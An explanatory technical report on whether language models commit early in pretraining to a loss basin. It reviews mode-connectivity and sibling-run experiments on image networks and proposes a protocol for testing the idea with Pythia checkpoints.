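# Testing whether large language models commit early in pretraining to the solution they end with

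## What is early basin commitment, and what has been shown in image networks?

Early basin commitment is the hypothesis that a neural network's training run settles into the neighbourhood of its final solution long before training ends. "Commitment" means that chance differences in later training, such as the order of the data, no longer change which neighbourhood the run ends in. There is good evidence for this in some image classifiers. If a network is copied after an early point in training, the two copies can see the remaining data in different orders and still finish close to each other in a measurable sense. Whether the same is true of large language models during pretraining is an open question.

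A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model processes a very large body of text in small batches. After each batch, an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The learning rate controls the size of these adjustments, and engineers usually raise it over a short warm-up and then lower it on a schedule. During training they also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from which training can resume.

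The loss is the score that training is designed to lower. For a language model, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats per token. A loss of 2.80 corresponds to a typical probability of about 6% for the correct token, and a loss of 3.40 to about 3.3%. Image classifiers have the same kind of loss, computed over labels, but papers on them often report the error instead, which is the share of images the network labels wrongly.

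Two training runs with identical settings rarely end with identical weights. The batches arrive in a different order, image pipelines flip and crop pictures at random, and the hardware adds tiny irregularities to the arithmetic. These differences are called training noise, and most of it comes from data order. Occasionally the noise has a large effect. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), four language models were trained on deliberately corrupted text in runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. Two runs diverged, with the loss rising sharply and staying high, and two remained stable. More often, runs finish with nearly the same loss but quite different weights, and measuring how different they really are takes some geometry.

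### Basins, barriers and reordered neurons

A model's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A model with a billion weights is a point in a billion-dimensional space, called weight space, and a training run is a path through it. Every point has a loss, which can be pictured as the height of a landscape. Each point on the straight line between two trained models is also a model, which blends their weights in some proportion. These blends can be evaluated without further training.

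Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights of two trained models and $L$ the loss. The loss barrier between them is

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss of the blended model. The other two subtract the value the loss would have if it changed linearly from one original model to the other. Suppose two language models finish with losses of 2.80 and 2.84 nats per token, and the model halfway between them has a loss of 3.40. The interpolated value at halfway is 2.82, so the excess is 0.58 nats. If no other blend has a larger excess, the barrier is 0.58. This is a large barrier, because the halfway model gives the correct token only a little over half the probability that the original models give it.

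Some papers subtract the average of the two endpoint losses at every point on the line, rather than the loss interpolated between them. This makes almost no difference when the endpoint losses are similar, but it matters when one model is clearly worse. For example, if the loss rises evenly from 2.80 at one end to 3.20 at the other, there is no hump, but subtracting the average of 3.00 gives a "barrier" of 0.20 at the worse end. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses the interpolated version because it follows from the definition of convexity. That version is also safer for comparing models of unequal quality.

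Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is about zero. A basin is a region of weight space in which straight lines between trained models stay at low loss, so a clear barrier puts two models in different basins. The restriction to straight lines matters because researchers have repeatedly found curved low-loss paths between networks that no straight low-loss line can join. One reason to care about straight lines is a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues, recounted in the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that two solutions must work by different internal mechanisms if no straight low-loss line can join them, even after their neurons are reordered. The conjecture doesn't imply the converse, so two models without a barrier between them may still use different mechanisms.

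Two networks that compute the same function can still have a barrier between them if their neurons are ordered differently. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum over hidden units, $f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x+b_j)$, where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and offset coming into unit $j$, $a_j$ holds the weights going out of it, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that swapping two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in weight space with exactly the same function, because it only reorders the sum. This is called permutation symmetry. Ten units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, note that the same symmetry holds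 for the channels of convolutional image networks and for the attention heads of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Nothing makes two runs from different random starts put the same feature in the same unit, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated units and gives a network that performs badly. Researchers therefore often look for a reordering that lines up one network with the other before they measure the barrier. This works better for pairs of networks than for larger groups. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, showed that earlier evidence supported only a separate reordering for each pair, not a single reordering that connects a network to all the others.

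### Copying a run part-way through

The main evidence for early commitment comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Their method, which they named instability analysis, goes like this:

1. Start a network from random weights and train it normally up to step $k$.
2. Copy it, so that two identical networks exist at step $k$.
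3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own data order and its own random flips and crops.
4. Walk along the straight line between the two finished networks and record how far the error climbs above the average of the two ends.

They then repeated the procedure for other values of $k$, including $k=0$, where the copies share only their random starting weights. The trunk is the shared stretch of training before step $k$, the branch point is step $k$, and the two copies are sibling runs. The commitment point is the earliest branch point after which siblings end alike, by the stated measure.

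Frankle and colleagues measured error, which is easier to interpret than loss for a classifier. They evaluated 30 points along each line and averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data order. They counted a network as stable once the rise in error fell below 2%. The five networks they tested reached that threshold at very different times.

| Network | Training images | Siblings share a basin from |
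|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | initialization |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% of training |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (larger photographs, a thousand classes) | 16% of training |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% of training |

LeNet, a small network on an easy task, needs no trunk. The two ImageNet networks need a trunk roughly five to thirteen times as long, as a share of training, as the two CIFAR-10 networks. The architecture and training recipe change along with the dataset, and five networks are too few to separate the causes, so these results don't establish a trend with difficulty or scale. The first 20% of training is also a long period to call "early", since it would be three trillion tokens in a language-model run of 15 trillion.

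Siblings that branch later have less time to drift apart, and their updates are smaller because the learning rate usually falls over a run. The barrier between them might therefore shrink simply because they do not move far, regardless of the network's state at the branch point. Frankle and colleagues tested this by resetting the learning-rate schedule at the branch point and giving the siblings a full-length training run from there. Networks copied after the early unstable period still ended in the same basin. This rules out a shortage of remaining training as the explanation, so the difference comes from the network's state at step $k$. Any experiment on language models will need a similar control.

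The work on commitment points was motivated by pruning. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have reached the same accuracy if trained alone from the original starting weights. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey of ways to combine trained networks, reports that the sparsest subnetworks found by repeated pruning train to full accuracy only when the outcome of training is robust to noise. This suggests that the commitment point marks a real change in training and is not just an artifact of comparing networks along a straight line between their weights.

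In an appendix, Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that two siblings classify differently. The count did not track the barrier, so two siblings can share a basin and still classify some images differently.

### The chaotic first epochs

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, ran the same kind of experiment and measured several other properties of the networks alongside the barrier. They mainly studied ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes. In runs of 200 epochs (passes through the training images), the barrier between siblings fell to zero once the branch point was two to three epochs in, or 1% to 1.5% of the run. These runs used a constant learning rate, so the barrier's disappearance cannot be due to the scheduled drops in learning rate that other experiments use.

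They call the period before this point chaotic, because the basin that a sibling reaches depends on which batches it sees. They also tracked the network's neural tangent kernel, which records, for every pair of images, how much a small weight update made for one image would shift the network's output on the other. The kernel changed fast while the barrier was falling, then slowed to a steady drift once the barrier had gone.

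A network can have its basin fixed at around 1% of training and still learn features that matter for its accuracy long afterwards. Fort and colleagues stopped normal training at a chosen epoch, replaced the network with its linear approximation at that point, and trained only the approximation from then on. An approximation taken after three or four epochs did far better than one taken at the start, but the approximation matched full training only when they waited until epoch 30 to 90, which is 15% to 45% of the run.

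The siblings' predictions support the same conclusion. Fort and colleagues took the share of test images on which two siblings disagree and divided it by the share expected if their mistakes were independent. (For two ten-class classifiers with 8% error each, independent mistakes would produce disagreement on about 15% of images.) This distance was smaller within a basin than between basins, but not zero. It kept shrinking as they moved the branch point later, even after the barrier had reached zero. This is somewhat at odds with the appendix, in which disagreement did not track the barrier. Both results still imply that the barrier and the predictions can give different commitment points for the same network, and that a zero barrier alone does not show that two models behave alike.

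In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) repeated the sibling experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. They measured both the loss and its curvature along the line between siblings. Curvature is how sharply the loss bends upward in the steepest direction around a point. When siblings branched early, the loss rose proportionally more than the curvature between them. With later branch points, the loss was nearly flat, but the curvature still rose in the middle.

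The explanation borrows from statistical physics. It pictures a ball in a valley with a level floor and walls that close in towards the middle of the valley's length. Without noise, no force pushes the ball along the floor. If noise constantly jostles the ball from side to side, it keeps hitting the walls where the valley is narrow, which on average pushes it towards the wider parts. In the simplest model the potential is $V(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}g(y)x^2$, where $y$ is the position along the floor, $x$ the position across it and $g(y)$ the steepness of the walls. Averaging over the jostling gives an effective potential $T\ln g(y)$, where $T$ is the strength of the noise. In a real network $T$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

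Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this push in Wide ResNets, another family of image classifiers. They found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks, placed models part-way along a path, and trained them further while keeping them on it. The models moved back to the nearer end. They moved faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as the theory predicts, and in one case they moved against a slight rise in the loss. Ordinary training would therefore be very unlikely to carry a model across such a region, even where there is no loss barrier. If this also holds for siblings, a run may keep narrowing down its final position after the measured barrier has stopped changing.

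### Perturbing a single weight

In the experiments described so far, the siblings receive different noise at every step from the branch point onwards, so a barrier at the end could come from any of those steps or from all of them together. Kwok and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a method they call spawn-and-perturb. They train a network to step $t$, copy it, and add one small random change to the copy's weights. Then they train both networks to the end on the same batches, with the same flips and crops and deterministic arithmetic. They confirmed that without the added change, the two networks finish identical. Any difference at the end must therefore come from that change, whose time and size they know.

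They disturbed the network either in the direction of a single extra training step on a random batch, which mimics the effect of real noise, or in a random direction. They expressed the size of both disturbances relative to the scale of the network's initial weights, and measured the barrier in training loss at 11 points along the line, averaged over three runs.

The main results are for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% of the initial scale, the smallest used, is enough to leave a large barrier at the end. Kwok and colleagues then applied this disturbance to fewer and fewer weights, and the barrier still appeared when they altered only one weight out of roughly a million. A change of that size is well below the irregularities introduced by hardware, so in practice reproducing a basin would require deterministic arithmetic as well as the same starting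 weights and data order.

This sensitivity does not last. The same disturbances left much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, while the learning rate was still in its warm-up, which took up the first 2% of the run. By the halfway mark, only a very large disturbance, about 10% of the initial scale, left a barrier. The 0.5% figure is consistent with the 3% that instability analysis gave for the same architecture, because a single disturbance is a gentler test than thousands of steps of independent noise. When Kwok and colleagues ran both tests side by side, the single disturbance gave lower barriers. Resistance to disturbance rises steeply at first and keeps rising throughout training, so the point at which a run counts as committed depends on how strongly it is disturbed. I don't think these numbers identify a single commitment point, and Kwok and colleagues do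 not propose one.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the diverging copies differ only in the order of their units, since training might shuffle the units' roles even though the copies start out identical. They searched for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together and measured the barrier again, but it did not fall. They grant that a better search might lower it, but think this unlikely because the same algorithm does lower barriers between networks that start from different random weights. The internal representations of the two copies also grew less alike as the barriers grew, so networks in different basins probably compute different functions.

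It is less clear what exactly becomes fixed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) offers a possible answer in the top singular vectors of the weight matrices, the few directions that carry most of a matrix's effect. Linearly connected networks tend to share these vectors. Random perturbations applied long before the vectors had converged raised the barrier between the final networks, and the agreement between their singular vectors disappeared at the same time. The paper speculates that blending two networks preserves their main directions if they share them, and otherwise weakens those directions and raises the loss.

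The training setup also affects how easily networks with the same starting weights separate. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of such networks with different noise, varying the optimizer, architecture, dataset and learning-rate schedule. For an eight-layer network without nonlinearities, trained at a moderate learning rate, the error barrier on test images was 0.06% with plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum and about 74% with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Convolution, attention and harder datasets also raised barriers. Warm-up lowered them: in a small network trained with Adam at a high learning rate, it cut the test barrier from 2.86% to 0.23%. Since warm-up changes only the first 5% of those runs, Altıntaş and colleagues took this as a sign that training determines connectivity early.

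All of these results are for image classifiers, or for still simpler networks trained on the same image datasets. The networks have at most tens of millions of weights and are trained on the same images many times. Large language models are attention-based transformers, usually trained with a variant of Adam, and most of their text is used only once or a few times. Some of these differences raised barriers in the small experiments, but warm-up, which language-model developers also use, lowered them, so the image results give no firm prediction in either direction. Kwok and colleagues did include language models, but only in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The rest of this report is about whether pretraining itself commits a language model to a basin, and how far into the run this happens.

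## What result would show that a language model commits early?

An experiment can refute the claim that language models commit early only after someone defines "commit" and "early". The experimenter must choose a measure for comparing the finished siblings, a source of variation that makes them differ, and a threshold below which they count as alike. Depending on these choices, the same training run can count as committing in its first few per cent or not at all.

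Let $D_\nu(k)$ be the average difference between finished siblings that branched at step $k$, where $D$ is the measure and $\nu$ the source of variation. For a threshold $\varepsilon$, the commitment point is

$$k^*(D,\nu,\varepsilon)=\min\{\,k : D_\nu(j)\le\varepsilon \ \text{for every branch point } j\ge k\,\}.$$

The words "for every" keep a chance early dip from counting as commitment. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that agreement between models with different seeds rises and falls during training, even as each model steadily improves. Those were independent runs, but siblings could behave the same way.

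A small experiment in *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the measure and the threshold. They trained 32 GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a batch and kept everything else identical to an untouched twin run. At the end, the weights of a changed run and its twin were 44% as far apart as those of two runs with different seeds, but the barrier between them was 3% as high (0.148 nats, against 4.93 between seeds). The barrier was about the same whether the new row held fluent prose or random characters.

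Speck and Shepard conclude that the changed row moved the model within its basin. That holds if the threshold is, say, 5% of the barrier between seeds, but not if it is 0.02 nats. The measured barrier is 0.148 nats, which means that the worst blend gives the correct token about 14% less probability than the interpolated loss implies. Using a percentage also makes this barrier look small, because the loss between different seeds climbs to about 8.1 nats, where a model predicts very little. An absolute threshold is safer. The experimenter should set it before seeing the results, just above the noise floor, which is the difference measured between models that should count as the same.

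Whether a model appears committed also depends on what is varied. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model after either making a tiny change to its training state or switching it to a different stream of text. After 1,000 steps, the tiny changes altered the model's top choice of next token in at most 1.9% of cases, while the different text altered it in 8.7%. A model could therefore keep its solution after small disturbances but still change it if the data order changed.

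Changing the data mix is an even stricter test, because it changes what the model learns about as well as when. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that matched in refusals, instruction following and capability after a first round of fine-tuning. The models diverged under identical further training, depending on the data they had seen in the last part of pretraining. This result is compatible with early commitment to a basin, but it rules out the broader claim that nothing late in pretraining matters.

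For a run of 20 trillion tokens, testable versions of the claim might read as follows:

- Siblings that receive the remaining text in different orders after the first trillion tokens finish with a barrier below 0.02 nats.
- The same siblings also show no more behavioural divergence (difference in their outputs) than the noise floor.
- Siblings that receive different proportions of code and web text after the first trillion tokens still finish with a barrier below 0.02 nats.

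Any of these could hold while the others fail.

### Early by which clock?

A commitment point is a step number, and whether that step is early depends on how training time is measured. Di Carlo and colleagues sometimes use effective time, which is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Their standard image-training schedule lasts 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by five at 30%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the run. Counting in epochs, the first 60 contribute 60 × 0.1 = 6.0 units of effective time, the next 60 contribute 1.2, and the last 80 contribute about 0.18. A branch point at epoch 60 is therefore 30% of the way through training by steps but 81% by effective time, so siblings that branch there have little movement left even though most of their epochs remain.

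Language-model schedules can have the same effect. Speck and Shepard lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. They report that the distance between a changed run and its twin had reached 92% of its final value by step 5,049, roughly halfway through the run. About 78% of the run's summed learning rate falls before that step, so the schedule explains part of this apparent early settling.

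When the learning rate is constant, steps, tokens and effective time give similar measures of how far training has progressed, but the loss can give a very different one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open language models, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that trained for 1.1 million steps of about 20 million tokens each. Step 11,000 is 1% of that run by steps and tokens, and slightly less by effective time because of warm-up. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary of 250,624 tokens would have a loss of 12.4 nats. Suppose, using invented figures, that the loss falls to 3.0 by step 11,000 and finishes at 2.0. The model would then make 90% of its improvement in the first 1% of its steps. Those steps cover 219 billion tokens, 88 times as much text as Speck and Shepard's models were trained on in total.

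Steps and tokens also give different timings if the batch size changes during a run. Tokens are the best measure for questions about cost or when to intervene, because developers plan data and budgets in tokens. The loss is more useful for comparing models of different sizes. Effective time helps to show whether sibling runs could have moved apart. If a study reports its branch points in steps, tokens, loss and effective time, readers can check whether the model commits early by each measure.

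### How language-model pretraining differs

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) point out in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* that most evidence on mode connectivity still comes from small image classifiers. They extend it to an image generator and a small image-text model, but they look for curved paths between independent runs, which doesn't show when sibling runs commit to a solution. The sibling experiment can be run on language models with some changes.

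Language models train on most of their text only once or a few times, so if two runs branch from the same checkpoint and each samples new text, their data will differ in content as well as order. To test the effect of order alone, both runs must train on the same remaining text in different orders and be compared only after both have finished it.

Language model training also has no natural end point. A classifier can reach a training loss close to zero, but text is never fully predictable, and developers usually stop at a planned number of tokens while the loss is still falling. Five of the six *K2-Horizon* models kept their peak learning rate until the end of pretraining. The developers then averaged the last few checkpoints and lowered the rate during a further stage of about 1.1 trillion tokens. Siblings compared before that stage would still have noise in their weights from the high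 learning rate.

This jitter may affect the barrier. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters. Dividing the learning rate by 16 gave nearly the same loss curve as multiplying the batch size by 16. This fits their theory that the noise in late training depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Annealing, which lowers the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, removes much of that noise. A fair comparison would require annealing both siblings in the same way and reporting the barrier before and after.

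At the branch point, the siblings share the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Adam and its variants keep two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Liu and colleagues disturbed the weights and each of these averages separately in a 77-million-parameter model. After 200 steps, the relative distance between the updates of the disturbed and undisturbed runs was almost the same in all three cases: 0.505 for the weights, 0.507 for the gradient average and 0.529 for the average of squares. So a commitment point is a property of the whole training state, not just the weights.

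Finally, the data mix changes between stages. The largest *K2-Horizon* model switched to a new mix after 7.05 of its 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, with a 1,000-step warm-up at the switch. After pretraining, it trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of longer documents, reasoning and records of software agents at work. A run that had stopped responding to data order under the old mix might respond again under the new one. Siblings that stop before such a switch can only identify a commitment point for the stage they trained in.

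### Why late agreement proves little

Two sibling runs that branch at the last step are identical, and siblings that branch shortly before it have hardly any time to diverge. Every run therefore has a commitment point for any threshold above zero, so finding one late in training is to be expected.

Sibling runs can diverge slowly. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the distance between a changed run and its twin was 1.4 after fifty steps and 8.7 after a hundred, compared with 237 at the end of training. If they had stopped after a hundred steps, the two models would have looked almost the same, even though the learning rate was near its peak.

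A falling learning rate makes the problem worse. Liu and colleagues slightly disturbed a small model at different points in its 5,000-step training run, then trained the disturbed and undisturbed copies on the same batches. After 1,000 more steps, the two copies disagreed on about 27% of top next-token choices if the disturbance came at step 2,000, and on 1% to 1.5% if it came at step 4,000. In both cases the copies' average losses differed by at most 0.06 nats.

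Liu and colleagues have strong evidence for sensitivity but only weak evidence for commitment, although the contrast looks like a model that commits somewhere between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The later checkpoint may have been stable only because its lower learning rate made each step smaller. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate alone had a correlation of 0.98 with how far apart the copies' updates ended. The contrast also appeared in a run with 0.8 times the learning rate, but scaling the whole schedule still leaves the later checkpoint with the smaller steps.

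The image studies dealt with this problem by restarting the learning-rate schedule at the branch point. With long runs at a constant learning rate, a simpler control is to give every pair of siblings the same amount of training after it branches. In a run like the 7-billion-parameter one, one pair could branch at step 110,000 and another at step 550,000. Each would train for 200,000 steps at the same learning rate and on the same data mix, followed by the same short annealing. If the later pair has a much lower barrier, the difference must come from the state of the network at the branch point. Equal barriers would show no sign of commitment between those steps, however small the barrier becomes for pairs that branch near the end.

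The siblings must also have moved well apart in weight space. A zero barrier between two models that have barely moved shows only that the loss is smooth over short distances.

### Different measures give different dates

Two measures of the same siblings can give different dates for when a run commits. In the image experiments by Di Carlo and colleagues, when siblings branched late enough that the loss was nearly flat along the line between them, the curvature still rose along that line. An experimenter who looks only at the loss would therefore date commitment earlier than one who looks at curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues compared the two quantities by dividing each one's largest value on the line by its smallest, a ratio they call the instability.

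The instability ratio would be misleading for a language model because the model's loss is already high. If the loss on the path between two classifiers rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the ratio is 3. The same rise of 0.02 nats in a language model with a loss of 2.80 gives a ratio of 1.007. The barrier avoids this problem because it subtracts the interpolated loss instead of dividing by it. Curvature needs its own noise floor because it varies by far larger factors than a language model's loss.

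There is some reason to expect a similar gap between the two dates in language models. In tests that kept an image network on a low-loss path, Di Carlo and colleagues found that Adam responded more strongly to changes in curvature than plain gradient descent. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the balance between loss and curvature. In their model of late training, the probability of finding a run in basin $i$ is

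$$P(i)\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{F_i}{\tau}\right),\qquad F_i=L_i+\frac{\tau}{2}\log\det H_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the lowest loss in the basin, $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives there, and $\tau$ is the strength of the noise. The log-determinant is large when a basin is narrow in many directions. With more noise, a wide basin can therefore be more likely than a slightly deeper narrow one, and annealing shifts the preference back towards depth.

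Taken literally, the formula counts against early commitment, because it describes the balance a run reaches once it has had time to move freely between basins. A run that committed early would never reach that balance. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues don't settle whether runs commit early, because they measured the width of the valley around single runs, not the barriers between sibling runs.

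A model may also commit gradually, with no clear date. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the region around a language model in which random weight changes do little harm widens gradually throughout pretraining. The paper calls this region a basin, which is a looser use of the word than one based on straight lines between trained models. If the barrier between siblings also shrinks gradually, the commitment point will depend mostly on the threshold $\varepsilon$, so a study should publish the whole curve of $D_\nu(k)$ and not only the step at which it crosses $\varepsilon$.

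The table lists the main possible outcomes of an experiment that varies data order, gives all siblings equal room and anneals them the same way.

| Outcome | What the data would look like | What it would support or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The barrier and behavioural divergence both reach their noise floors for branch points in the first few per cent of tokens, and stay there | Supports early commitment. Refutes the view that the order of later data still decides which solution a run reaches |
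| Late | Both measures stay high for most branch points and drop only for those near the end of pretraining | Refutes early commitment. Supports a real but late commitment point, because equal room rules out the trivial explanation |
| Gradual | Both measures decline smoothly, and a small change of threshold moves the commitment point a long way | Refutes a distinct moment of commitment. Supports the weaker claim that sensitivity to data order falls during training |
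| Never | Equal-room siblings end equally far apart wherever they branch, and agree only if they stop soon after branching | Refutes commitment during pretraining, by that measure |
| Different for different abilities | The barrier vanishes early, but siblings keep differing in, for example, arithmetic or refusals until later branch points, which vary by ability | Supports early commitment to a basin. Refutes the claim that the basin settles how the model behaves |

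## How can sibling runs be started from public checkpoints?

A researcher can run the sibling experiment without training the trunk. Several groups have published checkpoint suites, which contain a model's weights from many points in its pretraining. The researcher can load one of these checkpoints and resume training several times, with the remaining text in a different order each time.

Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, is the most convenient suite for this. Its ten models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents of about 300 billion tokens (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints per run: one at step 0, ten at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

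### The protocol

1. Choose branch points on a logarithmic grid. In image networks the sensitivity to noise falls fastest near the start, so evenly spaced points would miss most of the change. On Pythia, a reasonable grid is step 0, 64, 512 and 1,000, then doubling up to 64,000. Step 1,000 is 0.7% of the run and step 64,000 is 45%.
2. Give every sibling the full training state from the branch point: the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the step count and the state of the random-number generator.
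3. Reshuffle only the text that the trunk has not yet used. Each sibling receives the same remaining text in its own order.
4. Keep the learning-rate schedule, batch size and all other settings of the original run.
5. Train every sibling to the end of the run, then anneal them all in the same way.
6. Compare every pair of siblings. Measure the loss barrier on held-out text, the behavioural divergence, and how far apart the weights have moved since the branch point.

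Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that Pythia's training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A new data seed therefore changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. To change only the order, the researcher has to shuffle the original run's remaining packed sequences. After step 1,000, there are 142,000 batches of 1,024 sequences left, or about 145 million sequences.

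Some experiments shuffle the training text within blocks, so that siblings have trained on the same text at certain points before the end. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, did this to compare models at several training lengths. *One Model, Two Paths* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for 134-million-parameter models, with text windows permuted inside fixed segments. Small blocks make the test weaker because they leave the large-scale order of the text unchanged. If siblings are compared only at the end of training, an unrestricted shuffle is better.

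Pythia's learning-rate schedule complicates the fifth step. The rate follows a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak, so the final weights still contain some noise from training. A short extra stage that lowers the rate to zero would remove much of it. The equal-room control also requires early and late siblings to train for the same number of steps at the same rate, but Pythia's rate falls from about 97% of its peak at step 16,000 to about 62% at step 64,000. The simplest solution is to train both pairs at the lower rate, since raising the rate for the later pair would disturb it in a way the original run never did.

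For the last step, researchers can also compare more than two siblings at once. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by David Yunis, reports this test on small image classifiers and a network that reproduces an audio signal. Yunis branched many siblings from one trunk and evaluated random blends of all their weights. Once the branch point was late enough, almost every blend had a lower training loss than the nearest sibling. This is stronger evidence of a shared basin than interpolating between pairs of siblings, and the test needs no further training.

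### Why the optimizer state matters

Adam's two running averages, $m$ for gradients and $v$ for their squares, change with each new gradient $g$, and together they set the weight's next step $\Delta\theta$:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The correction is large in the first steps of a run and fades afterwards.

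For a weight whose gradients are pure noise of typical size $\sigma$, averaging with the common setting $\beta_1=0.9$ shrinks $m$ to about $0.23\sigma$, while $\sqrt{v}$ stays near $\sigma$, so a normal step is about $0.23\eta$. If the optimizer file is missing and both averages restart at zero, the correction gives $\hat m=g$ and $\hat v=g^2$ after the first batch. Every weight in the model then moves by the full $\eta$, however small its gradient. For the weight with noisy gradients, this is more than four times the normal step. The first step can be even larger if the software keeps the old step count, because it then applies almost no correction. With $\beta_2=0.999$, that step is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}\approx 3.2$ times $\eta$, or about fourteen times the normal step.

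Siblings restarted this way take their oversized steps on different batches, so the restart itself may separate them and make the trunk look less committed than it was. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that this is a real danger, since disturbing Adam's averages changed later updates about as much as disturbing the weights did.

If a suite includes only weights, the researcher can train a single copy from the checkpoint in the original data order until the optimizer's moving averages have built up again, and branch from there. The slower average covers roughly $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, so a few thousand steps are enough at $\beta_2=0.999$, and far fewer at 0.95. The siblings then all share the effects of the restart. The branch point is a little later and the trunk is no longer exactly the published run, but the siblings start from a consistent training state.

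Engineers often restart the learning rate with a second warm-up when they resume training without the optimizer state. At step 100,000 of a Pythia run, the learning rate is about 29% of its peak, so warming up to the peak would more than triple it. The added noise could push siblings out of a basin they would otherwise have stayed in, which would make commitment appear later than it was. A warm-up that only returns to the scheduled rate may have the opposite effect, because it keeps the siblings' first steps small. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoided both problems by restoring the optimizer's averages and continuing at the scheduled rate. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* restarted the schedule for a different reason, to give late siblings as much remaining training as early ones. For language models, the equal-room control achieves this without raising the learning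 rate.

### Four controls

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls these studies forked-run experiments and describes them as varying a single factor between continuations. Four other kinds of run help establish that that factor was data order.

The first control is an exact replay. The researcher restores Pythia at step 1,000, trains it on the original batches, and compares the result with the published checkpoint at step 2,000. A clear mismatch means that part of the restored state is wrong, such as the position in the data or the learning rate. According to a copy of the Pythia documentation at Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI has published the files the replay requires, which are the configuration files, the tokenized text and a script that rebuilds the original order of batches. The same documentation describes an April 2023 re-release of all the models to fix inconsistencies, so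 weights from before that date will not match.

Even a correct replay may not match the original run bit for bit, because hardware can round the same sums differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes partial reruns of a 150-million-parameter model on a different computing cluster and notes that losses logged during training are not reproducible from run to run.

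The second control is a pair of replays that differ only in hardware rounding. In the image experiments by Kwok and colleagues, a tiny change to a single weight at the start of training caused a barrier, and rounding may do the same to a language model. If rounding alone separates siblings branched at step 64 as much as reshuffling does, the barrier there shows that the model is unstable, but it doesn't show any effect specific to the order of the text. At later branch points, where rounding should no longer matter, the same replays provide the noise floor.

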